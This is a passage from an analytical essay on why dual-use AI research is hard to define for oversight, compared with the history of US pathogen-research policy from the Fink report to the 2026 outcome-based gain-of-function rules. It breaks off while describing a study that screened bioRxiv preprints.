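# AI's breadth of application and the difficulty of defining dual-use AI research

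## Dual use, research oversight and the argument from breadth

Dual-use research is scientific or technical work whose results people can use for both good and harm. Governments, funders and universities try to identify the small share that could do grave damage and review it before or during the work. Much of their experience comes from the life sciences, where US policy for years named particular disease agents and kinds of experiment. Researchers and officials disagree about whether this method would work for artificial intelligence (AI). Those who doubt it usually cite AI's breadth. One model may help with hiring, persuasion, drug design and mathematics, and later models may do things that current ones cannot.

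### Two meanings of "dual use"

The term "dual use" comes from export control, as Hähnel (2024) points out in *Conceptualizing dual use*, and there it means civil and military. The European Union's 2021 export regulation covers items, including software and technology, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". The US export rules have a similar definition but add terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to the military side. Nuclear fission is the standard example, since the Manhattan Project led to both power stations and the atomic bomb.

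In debates about research, the meaning of "dual use" has shifted from the contrast between civilian and military use towards the contrast between beneficial and harmful use. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy*, a study of how AI moves between civilian and defence research, also describes this shift. A program that searches other software for security holes is dual use in this newer sense even if no military uses it, because it can help a website's owner close the holes or help a thief break in.

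The two senses overlap, but neither contains the other. A burn dressing that both hospitals and army medics use has civil and military applications, but hardly anyone would call either harmful. In their early and wide-ranging survey, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) applied both senses to AI and called the contrast between benefit and harm the broader one. Research oversight mostly uses that broader sense.

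Taken literally, the term "dual use" covers almost everything. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023), Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of kitchen knives, which people need every day but which also account for at least half of knife crime. Yet it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. Hähnel describes a school of thought, the "intentionalists", for whom virtually any object counts as dual use because only the user's intention matters. Rival schools focus on the object's built-in properties or the social setting of its use. Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". That is probably true, but it doesn't help an official decide which grant applications need closer review.

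A usable category therefore needs a further condition. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, whether through malice or negligence. Life scientists and their funders similarly adopted the term "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) for work that someone could directly misapply to cause serious, broad harm. Export officials mostly rely on legal definitions without addressing the theory. Hähnel objects that the European definition determines which items count without explaining what they have in common, though that may be enough for a customs officer.

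### What an oversight system consists of

Research oversight is the review of projects by an institution, funder or government with the power to require changes or refuse support. To work, it needs a trigger that selects projects for review, a reviewer, a standard for judging the projects, and a means of enforcing the judgement.

The most familiar example is the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that protects people who take part in studies at American universities. Research comes before the board when it involves human subjects. Under the federal regulation *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, published online in the eCFR, risks to subjects must be as small as sound research design allows, and reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. The board enforces this standard by granting or withholding approval, a power that grew out of a condition on public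 funding.

These boards do not review most AI research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain that boards such as the one at Stanford, their own university, do not regard a study of an algorithm as a study of people. Even if the boards reviewed more AI research, their standard would suit it poorly, because the regulations tell them not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If volunteers test a new chatbot, for example, the board considers what might happen to the volunteers but not what a fraudster might later do with the chatbot.

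Bernstein and colleagues set up a separate panel to fill that gap, the Ethics and Society Review, and attached it to a grant programme for AI. When the programme wanted to fund a proposal, faculty from fields as varied as anthropology, medicine and computer science read the researchers' own account of its risks to society. The panel looked for reasonable ways to reduce the risks, given the benefits, without requiring researchers to eliminate them. The programme released no money until this exchange was over, but it kept the final decision. In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent all the large ones and 29% of the small ones back for at least one round of discussion. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the process had influenced the design of their project. This is their own impression rather than a comparison with unreviewed projects, but it suggests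 that review before the work starts can influence research. Dual use was among the issues the panel raised most often.

AI conferences intervene late in a project, when the authors have usually collected the data and run most of the experiments. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical problems. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found that 2,498 of 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 had been flagged, roughly one in twenty. Of the flagged papers, they traced 446 that were rejected or withdrawn and later reappeared in public. In 370 of these (83%), the authors had either ignored the concern or mainly reworded the text, without changing the methods and procedures at issue. The original reviewers have no control over a paper once it is rejected.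 The count leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of flagging, but it does not suggest strong oversight.

Governments have stronger ways to restrict research, such as withholding funding. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that makes a biological agent, such as a virus, more dangerous in specified ways. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Under the policy, the lead scientist assesses a proposal first, followed by a committee of at least five experts at the institution. A single national board then makes the final recommendation to the funder, ideally within 90 days.

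Who would oversee dual-use AI research is an open question. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, wants research ethics committees to do it, supported by checklists and by plans that researchers register in advance. Grinbaum and Adomaitis worry more about enforcement, since private companies fund most large language models and a threat to withhold public grants does not affect them. These difficulties are real but separate from the argument from breadth, which is about how to identify the projects that need oversight. Effective oversight requires both a way to identify those projects and a means of enforcement.

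### What makes an AI model general-purpose

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training. Developers feed it data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the data well. For a long time, developers mostly trained each model for one job. A spam filter, for example, labels each email as spam or not spam. It cannot translate the email, because those two labels are its only possible outputs. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues gave playing games, guiding vehicles and classifying images as typical tasks. They also noted that the techniques behind such systems were often quite general, even when each finished system did only one thing.

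A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform many tasks and that developers can build into many products. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, are the main example. Users describe the task in ordinary words when they use the model. Without modification, the same model can draft a job advertisement, rank the applicants, write a message designed to change someone's vote, find the bug in a program and suggest a change to a molecule. When developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or laboratory software, it becomes the core of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks.

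The designer of a spam filter chooses its purpose at the start and can write it into a grant proposal. With a general-purpose model, the companies that build products on it and the people who use those products make much of that choice, often after the research is over. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite OpenAI head Sam Altman's admission that his company had built a business around a technology it had not developed to solve any particular problem. The EU's AI Act makes a related distinction by setting specific duties for general-purpose models, while other parts of the Act apply only to AI systems sold as products.

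Breadth and dual use are different properties, since a narrow system can be dual-use. Software that steers a drone to an address does one job, but as Brundage and colleagues observe, a drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument from breadth runs as follows.

1. Oversight needs a trigger that selects few projects and, among them, most of the dangerous ones.
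2. The life sciences could build such a trigger from named agents and named types of experiment.
3. AI's uses are too many and too varied for a list of that kind.
4. AI's capabilities change faster than anyone can revise a list.
5. So dual-use categories for AI research are hard to draw.

Premise 1 requires a trigger to select few projects yet catch most of the dangerous ones, and meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet. Suppose a funder receives 10,000 proposals a year, 20 of them dangerous. A trigger that selects 100 proposals, including 18 of the dangerous ones, puts 1% of the work under review and catches 90% of the danger. Selecting all 10,000 would miss nothing but overwhelm the reviewers, while selecting five would leave at least 15 dangerous projects unreviewed. The premise would be false if oversight could work without selection. Stanford's panel, for instance,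 reviewed every AI proposal that one programme wanted to fund, and if reviewers could do the same across the whole field, no trigger would be needed. The premise would also be false if random checks deterred people well enough. The 2026 US policy has a small element of this, since the national board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists state that their work is not of the dangerous kind.

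The claim about the life sciences has to be in the past tense. According to *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, the policies of 2012 and 2014 covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reports that the July 2026 policy replaced frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach centred on consequences. Premise 2 would be false if much of the dangerous work fell outside the old list, or if most of the work the list caught was harmless. ASPR acknowledges that research outside the list may also be of concern, so the issue is how much of it there was and how dangerous it was. The premise serves to show that a trigger of this type can exist. Without it, AI might still be hard to sort, but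 it would no longer be an exception in contrast to biology.

Counting AI's uses is not enough to show whether premise 3 is true, because a list of dangerous uses can leave out the harmless ones, however many there are. The premise would be false if the gravest harms came from a handful of uses that someone could name in advance. It would also be false if dangerous projects shared some visible feature, such as the model's training data, that let an official recognise them without knowing their uses.

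Premise 4 depends on how fast the technology changes relative to how fast the people who keep the list can update it. US policies on biology research give a rough idea of the pace of updates, since officials issued policies in 2012 and 2014 and wrote new ones in 2024 and 2026. The premise would be false if a body with the right powers could amend a list within weeks of a new capability appearing, or if dangerous capabilities, as opposed to capabilities in general, arrived slowly. It would also be false if the list's entries were worded carefully enough to cover new capabilities without amendment.

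"Hard" in the conclusion does not mean "impossible", since legal definitions of dual-use AI models already exist. The doubt is whether such a category meets the demand in premise 1 and will keep meeting it as the technology changes. There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Premises 3 and 4 are about lists, but a category can instead be defined by the outcome of the research or by what a model has been shown to do. If a category of that sort selected few projects, caught most of the dangerous ones and led different reviewers to the same verdict on the same proposal, the conclusion would be false even if all four premises were true.

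## How pathogen research was sorted by agent and experiment

The argument's second premise, that biologists could build a trigger from named pathogens and named experiments, rests mostly on US policy between 2004 and 2024. The first US list contained only experiments. In 2001, Australian researchers had reported creating a virulent form of mousepox, a virus that infects mice. *Antipodal Biosecurity* (Smith and Kamradt-Scott, 2014) describes how the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, and to a far lesser extent the mousepox paper, drew attention to biology that could be used to cause harm. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gave the problem to a committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink.

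The committee's report, the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, came out in 2004, and most people call it the Fink report. It proposed special review for seven classes of experiment, those that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a disease-causing organism resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
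4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change the range of hosts that a pathogen infects;
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
7. help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The list named no organisms and applied to diseases of people, animals and crops. The roughly 400 institutional biosafety committees, which already checked genetic-engineering experiments, would review projects regardless of who paid for them. Fink's committee did not want a regulation to settle which research was acceptable. It argued that weighing an experiment's risks against its benefits takes scientific training, and that expertise in one field may not be enough to judge results in another.

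This committee noted that modern biology ranged from medicine and farming to cosmetics and soft drinks, that all of these areas were changing rapidly, and that it would be imprudent to predict the benefits and harms too far ahead. It therefore covered only microbes and their products, which it considered the most imminent biological threat, and expected that the list would have to grow. Premises 3 and 4 therefore apply to biology as well as AI, but biologists had the advantage of being able to start with one kind of thing, an organism that copies itself.

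### The definition and its three tests

The Fink committee also recommended a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2007 the board defined dual-use research of concern as work "reasonably anticipated" to yield findings, tools or materials that, if "directly misapplied" by someone else, would threaten public health, agriculture, animals, the environment or materiel (quoted in Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). When the government adopted the definition in 2012, it raised the threshold to a "significant" threat with "broad potential consequences" and added national security to the list of things under threat.

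To apply the phrase "reasonably anticipated", reviewers have to forecast the result of an experiment that nobody has yet done. Some researchers objected that if they knew the result in advance, they would not need to do the experiment. Epstein replies that any review meant to prevent harm has to look ahead, and that the only alternative to anticipating reasonably is to anticipate unreasonably. He is right, but his reply doesn't settle how likely an outcome must be. Officials did not explain the phrase until 2024, when they said that specialists in the relevant science must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results they consider technically possible but highly unlikely. A team trying to make a virus more transmissible would normally meet this test even if it doubted that it would succeed, while a team sequencing the genes of viruses from sick birds normally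 would not.

The word "directly" in "directly misapplied" is meant to exclude research that could contribute to harm only after years of further work. Almost any discovery about how a virus enters a cell could help a weapon-maker in that way. The 2012 policy did not define the word, and the 2024 version replaced it with the criterion that the result could be misused with no modification, or only a minor one.

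The last test is about the scale of the threat. A result that might help start a pandemic would meet it, but one that might help a poisoner kill one person would not. The reviewer has little guidance for cases in between, because none of the policies sets a number of deaths or a sum of money at which a threat becomes significant.

Applying all three tests to every grant would take a great deal of expert judgement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, acknowledges in the FAQ in its *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) that much life-sciences research could count as dual use. To limit the judgement needed, officials in 2012 added two lists to be checked before the definition, so that most projects would never have to be assessed against it.

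### Fifteen biological agents and seven effects

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) named 15 biological agents and toxins. They included the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola and Marburg viruses, the two smallpox viruses, highly pathogenic bird flu, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, and two livestock viruses. Federal rules already governed who could hold and transfer all 15, so a laboratory would know whether it had one.

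The second list contained seven effects, most of them from the Fink report. The drafters combined drug resistance and escape from detection into one entry. They added making a host population more susceptible, and recreating an extinct or eradicated biological agent if it was one of the 15. A project was checked against the definition only if it both used something from the first list and could reasonably be expected to produce something from the second.

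Either list alone would have covered far too much research. The Fink committee had observed that most experiments on disease-causing bacteria and viruses are attempts to find out what makes them virulent, so a list of effects alone would cover much of microbiology. With only a list of organisms, a new diagnostic test for Ebola would go to the same reviewers as an attempt to make Ebola spread more easily.

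In the early days of this system, NIH funded more than 50,000 projects a year, according to Smith and Kamradt-Scott, who draw on a 2013 report by the Congressional Research Service. Fewer than 800 involved a listed biological agent or toxin, and NIH designated ten of those as research of concern. The agent list alone removed over 98% of the projects, and the whole procedure left about one in 5,000. The procedure therefore meets the half of premise 1 that requires a trigger to select few projects. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether it also caught most of the dangerous ones, because the policy did not require anyone to apply the definition to the other 49,000.

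The mousepox experiment, which had helped to start the debate, would not have been covered, because mousepox is not on the list of agents. Nor is any coronavirus, although in 2014 officials were worried enough about the SARS and MERS viruses to suspend funding for some experiments on them. At a 2018 workshop, the lawyer Alta Charo described the limited list as an attempt to identify core concerns, according to the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018). That seems a fair description of the aim, but it also implies that there were concerns outside the core.

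### Who did what

The 2012 policy required the agencies that fund or conduct research to search their current and proposed projects, report the numbers to the White House within 60 to 90 days, and make a plan for reducing the risks of each project that met the definition. The plan might change the experiment's design, strengthen the laboratory's security, or determine how the results would be published. If that was not enough, the agency could ask the researchers to leave details out of their papers, or it could classify the work or refuse to fund it.

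Two years later, the *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) gave scientists and their institutions responsibility for the first review. It took effect in September 2015 and kept the same two lists. The lead scientist, or principal investigator, had to notify the institution as soon as a project involved one of the 15 biological agents and toxins, and to say whether any of the seven effects was likely. A committee of at least five people then checked whether the project involved a listed agent or toxin and decided for itself whether any of the effects was likely. If both were true, it applied the definition. Committee members who were involved in the project or had a direct financial interest in it had to step aside.

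If the project met the definition, the institution had 30 days to notify the funder and 90 to submit a draft plan for managing the risks. The funder was supposed to finalize the plan within another 60 days. The researchers were not allowed to do the work until the funder had approved a plan, and afterwards the committee reviewed the plan at least once a year. An institution that ignored these rules could lose federal funding, including for its other life-sciences projects.

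Federal funding also determined which institutions had to follow the policy. A university that received federal life-sciences funds had to review all its work on the 15 listed agents, even work that a company had paid for. A firm that took no federal life-sciences money was strongly encouraged, but not required, to do something similar. Institutions could extend their own reviews to research outside the lists, but the federal government would not oversee those reviews.

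### Bird flu in ferrets

Late in 2011 the NSABB examined two draft papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass between people. Two teams had produced forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. No general US policy covered such work at the time, so the board saw the experiments only after they were finished.

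If the 2012 policy had been in force when the teams applied for funding, their research would have been easy to sort. Highly pathogenic bird flu is on the first list, and increased transmissibility is on the second. The research also fits the definition. The researchers could reasonably anticipate a transmissible virus because they were trying to make one, the board thought that certain details in the drafts could enable direct misuse, and a flu pandemic would clearly be a significant threat. Epstein also concludes that the policy would have covered this research.

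Everyone agreed that the experiments deserved special scrutiny, but deciding what to do about them was harder. The board first advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the sensitive details. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, it recommended publishing both in full, one by a unanimous vote and the other by 12 votes to 6. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including the papers' lead authors, had agreed to suspend this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

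Epstein also criticizes the 2012 policy, which the government released within weeks of those votes, for holding research that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than research with much milder possible consequences. Even a project that met every criterion needed only a plan for reducing its risks, unless the funder decided otherwise.

### Horsepox, which was not on the list

In 2018, Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had built an infectious horsepox virus from manufactured pieces of DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that scientists believe has died out in nature. The team did the work at a Canadian university with money from an American company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics worried less about horsepox itself than about what someone who wanted to recreate smallpox might learn from the work.

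The US lists contain both smallpox viruses but not horsepox, so the policy would not have covered the project. The seventh effect, recreating an extinct biological agent, applies only to the 15 listed agents, though it seems to fit the project. An American university with federal funding could have done the same work without having to review it under the policy. The project's Canadian location and private funding also put it outside the policy.

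One could argue that the horsepox work met the definition, because the knowledge might apply to smallpox, a virus that has killed enormous numbers of people, or that it didn't, because moving from horsepox to smallpox takes more than "direct" misapplication. Reviewers might have split on this as the NSABB did over the ferrets, but they didn't have to decide because horsepox was not on the list. Checking a list is an efficient way to screen 50,000 projects, but it can miss an unusual project that raises the same worry with a different organism. The Fink report gave the synthesis of smallpox as an example of its seventh class and required no particular organism, so a reviewer using it would at least have had grounds to ask whether the horsepox work was a concern.

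### A separate rule for pandemic pathogens

After the ferret papers, officials added a second policy alongside the first, with stricter conditions. In February 2013 the US health department required its own higher-level review of proposals likely to make H5N1 transmissible between mammals through the air. After Chinese authorities reported deaths from another bird flu, H7N9, early that year, the department extended the rule to that virus in August. Adding an agent to a list can therefore take months rather than years, at least when people are dying and one department controls the list.

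The 2013 rule also allowed researchers to make a virus of this kind only if it could arise naturally, a condition Epstein calls the most important. He reasons that otherwise the experiment creates the danger it is meant to study, and the laboratory is the only likely source of an outbreak.

In 2014 federal laboratories had a series of accidents, including one in which cultures of a milder flu turned out to contain H5N1. In October the government suspended funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It wanted a general policy before the work resumed, and in 2016 the NSABB proposed one without a list of organisms. The proposed policy covered experiments based on the pathogen they could be expected to produce, whatever the researchers started with. A White House policy of January 2017 adopted this approach and applied it to "enhanced potential pandemic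 pathogens", meaning pathogens made more transmissible or virulent, so that they were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The White House exempted surveillance and vaccine development, whereas the board had only expected most such work to fall outside its policy.

The health department put this into practice in December 2017 and reviewed four proposals over the next seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of a third, and rejected the fourth. People who had helped write the policy were surprised that there were so few. Epstein compares this number with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might generate such pathogens. Some respondents may work at the same institution, but the gap is still large. Either many of them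 misunderstood the category, or most of the research was escaping review. Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. Both reflect a weakness that a list of named agents avoids, since people can check whether they have anthrax more easily than they can predict what a modified virus will do.

The dispute over coronavirus research in Wuhan involved the same difficulty. NIH had funded work there on engineered bat coronaviruses and judged that it fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 policy, but required the work to stop if a new strain grew more than ten times as well as the original. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, which Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, denied. Paul used the term for any research that makes a virus more dangerous, while Fauci used it for research that required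 review under the 2017 policy. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to its decision, given how much judgement the trigger for review required.

### Two categories in 2024

In May 2024 the White House science office issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which replaced the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. Its Category 1 expanded the old lists, and its Category 2 continued the rule on pandemic pathogens.

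| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the research involves | All biological agents and toxins under the federal possession rules, and most other human pathogens that need high-containment laboratories | A pathogen able to cause a pandemic, or any pathogen that the work is likely to turn into one |
| What it is likely to do | One of nine outcomes, such as greater virulence or resistance to treatment | Make the pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in people; or create, use or transfer an extinct or already enhanced one |
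| Final test | The definition of research of concern | A significant threat to public health, health systems or national security from an enhanced or extinct pandemic pathogen |
| Who reviews it | The institution and the funding agency | The same two, with a further panel at the level of the government department |

The list of effects went from seven to nine when the drafters split three entries in two, for example by separating drug resistance and escape from detection, and moved the recreation of extinct pathogens to Category 2. The scope widened mostly through the longer list of organisms and small changes of wording. The old list exempted experiments that disrupt immunity if they had a clinical or agricultural justification, but the new one did not. The drafters also removed the word "broad" from the definition, so a significant threat was enough even if its consequences were confined.

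Category 1 still required both a covered agent and a covered type of experiment. Horsepox research would probably have fallen outside it again, because NIH's hazard classification puts most poxviruses other than smallpox and mpox in a group below the ones the policy covered. Horsepox is not an obvious candidate for Category 2 either, since nobody expects it to spread uncontrollably among people.

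Category 2 dropped the exemptions for vaccines and surveillance. It also dropped the condition that an enhanced pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, which in 2017 had replaced the requirement that the pathogen could arise naturally. Epstein calls this the biggest surprise in the policy. The benefits of the research still had to justify its risks, but he fears that researchers could now claim almost any benefit for fundamental knowledge.

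He also found two gaps in the trigger. It covers modified pathogens, so someone who began with a harmless microbe might fall outside it. He would close that gap by changing "any pathogen" to "any microorganism". Someone might also design a new pathogen from scratch, perhaps eventually with AI design tools, so there would be no original organism to modify. The binding rules did not cover research done entirely by computer in any case; the policy addressed it in voluntary guidance.

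Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to ASPR, a presidential order on 5 May directed agencies to revise or replace it. The July 2026 replacement removed the list of biological agents.

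## Why US policy replaced the agent list with outcomes

In 2006, six years before the government adopted its list of 15 agents, a committee of the Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council, led by Stanley Lemon and David Relman, urged officials to recognise the limits of any such list. The committee wanted them to look at the properties that make a pathogen or toxin dangerous, and at how new technology could change those properties. A list contains organisms that people already fear, so it misses research that could make a harmless microbe harmful.

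Later critics complained that lists are both too specific and too ambiguous. A list that names smallpox but not horsepox is too specific, while a name such as "anthrax" leaves it unclear whether the list covers a weakened vaccine strain or a hybrid of a listed microbe and an unlisted one. Drafters can resolve such ambiguities by adding entries, but that makes the list even more specific.

The argument for lists is that they are clear. A scientist can tell whether a project uses a listed organism before writing the proposal, and two universities will nearly always give the same answer. That matters most when a wrong answer carries a penalty. Officials gave up the list of organisms only for deciding which experiments are dangerous. The July 2026 policy leaves in force the federal rules on who may possess certain pathogens, which depend on a list. It also orders officials to draw up a new list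 of foreign countries, institutions and people whose involvement rules out federal funding for research abroad.

### The order of May 2025

The change began with Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which President Trump signed the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. It suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work until a new policy was in place. NIH's definition, as reproduced by the University of Maine, covers research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". NIH said it would end support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support elsewhere.

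According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts told *Science* that the order's wording was vague and too broad. The pauses that followed give that complaint some support. A Chinese account of the dispute, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused work was antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. Tuberculosis was not on the 2012 list, so a reviewer using that list would have skipped the tuberculosis projects at the first step.

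### Seven outcomes and a test of consequences

The US Government describes the July 2026 policy as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Dangerous gain-of-function research now means work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are greater harm from the agent, disrupted immunity to it, resistance to treatment or escape from detection, easier spread, a changed range of hosts, a more susceptible host population, and the re-creation of an extinct agent. Greater harm includes creating "mirror" organisms, which are built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

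Most of the seven outcomes go back to the Fink report, as the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The policy therefore still contains a list, but of effects. It replaces the 15 named organisms and toxins with a very wide definition of a biological agent, which covers any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources. Read literally, this includes bread mould and viruses that infect only bacteria. Doctors hope to use these viruses against drug-resistant infections, but altering one to kill more strains of bacteria would change its range of hosts, which is one of the seven outcomes.

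Nobody is likely to ban that work, but only the test of consequences excludes it. The old list of organisms had removed over 98% of NIH's projects before anyone needed to assess how serious a threat was. Reviewers now have to assess this far more often. The policy defines significant negative societal consequences as substantial harm to a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and the loss of trade in a farm commodity. Smaller effects on, say, tourism, fishing and health care can add up to a significant one. The definition still sets no threshold in deaths or money.

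In return, the new category covers cases that the old one missed. The last outcome applies to any extinct biological agent, so an American university with federal funding would now have to assess a project to rebuild horsepox. Its reviewers could consider what someone who wanted to make smallpox might learn from the work, because the policy counts an "information hazard" among the possible consequences. The mousepox experiment would no longer escape review simply because its virus infects mice. The drafters also dropped the requirement that someone could "directly misapply" the results, so the risk of a laboratory accident can now bring research into the category as easily as the risk of a weapon can.

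### Prohibited research and potential research

The policy divides this research into two categories. The government will not fund the first, dangerous gain-of-function research, and NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The second, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, is work that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes and have significant consequences. An agency may fund it only after a national review body has checked that it does not belong in the prohibited category.

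The ferret experiments would be easy to classify, because the definition covers work that "seeks" one of the outcomes. A project whose dangerous result would be a side effect is harder to classify. Suppose a team grows an animal virus in human cells to make a vaccine, and specialists see a one-in-ten chance that the virus will become better at infecting people. If one in ten counts as a "substantial risk", the government cannot pay for the project, but if it counts only as a potential outcome, the national body can consider the project.

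The policy gives little guidance on that choice. It keeps the 2024 standard of "non-trivial likelihood", which sets a rough minimum for potential research. "Substantial risk" presumably means a higher threshold, but the drafters did not define it, even though it determines whether research can be funded.

A project's usefulness may also affect its classification. The drafters say in a footnote to the definition that reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its possible harm to society. Two projects with the same biological risk might therefore be classified differently because one could lead to a vaccine. This makes the category harder to apply consistently, though it may well be a sensible way to decide what to fund.

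The policy also changes the purpose of a risk plan. Under the 2012 and 2014 rules, a plan usually allowed a worrying experiment to go ahead under conditions. Now the plan must change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research.

### Who has to check

Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must now evaluate all their life-sciences research, including privately funded work. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented this as a principle of the policy in the *Wall Street Journal*, saying that "the entirety of the biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks" (quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The ban does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a listed foreign entity.

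The lead scientist must confirm the first judgement in writing and consider risks the policy describes as "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." A designated official at the institution then certifies the application. If a funded project unexpectedly starts to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, false certifications could also expose institutions to the False Claims Act, which the government uses against people who obtain federal money by deception.

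The national body's members will include officials and specialists in fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to law enforcement and ethics. The body can randomly audit at most 25% of negative attestations, in which scientists declare that their work is not of the dangerous kind. If scientists filed 50,000 of these a year, about as many as the projects NIH used to fund, the body could audit up to 12,500, but the policy sets no minimum. If a scientist and an auditor disagree about what "substantial risk" means, the audit shows only that the standard is unclear.

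### Guidance and objections

The review body is due by 18 October 2026, 90 days after the policy's date, and funding agencies have until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions must have their committees in place by mid-January 2027. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research that NIH had paused stays paused until the agency sets its own requirements. By 25 September, the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2026) was covering feedback on new implementation guidance for high-risk research. The guidance is supposed to define review standards, so it could still settle the boundary between prohibited and potential research.

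Microbiologists object mainly to the ban. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said that stopping the broadly defined categories of research would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for spending on safer laboratories and training instead. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. Horsepox is one example of such a gap, although a longer list of viruses would also have covered it.

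The objection most relevant to defining a category comes from Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of this research. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance" (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), he said the possible implementations of the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His complaint is hardly a defence of risky experiments, and one would expect it when officials replace a list with a judgement about consequences.

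Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious-disease research in general. Whether or not that was the intention, scientists who cannot tell which research the policy covers have good reason to avoid the whole area, because they may lose federal life-sciences funding for five years if they misjudge it. It is too early to say how many will avoid it.

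### Counting the worrying preprints

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much research reviewers would find if they dropped the list of organisms and looked for worrying outcomes. The researchers screened 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, where biologists share work before peer review. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords from the 2024 US policy and an international export-control list, which left 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria were based on the categories for dual-use research of concern, three concerned pandemic pathogens, and the researchers devised the other five to capture sensitive technical detail. The model scored every paper three times, and the researchers flagged a paper if it averaged at least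 3 on any criterion.

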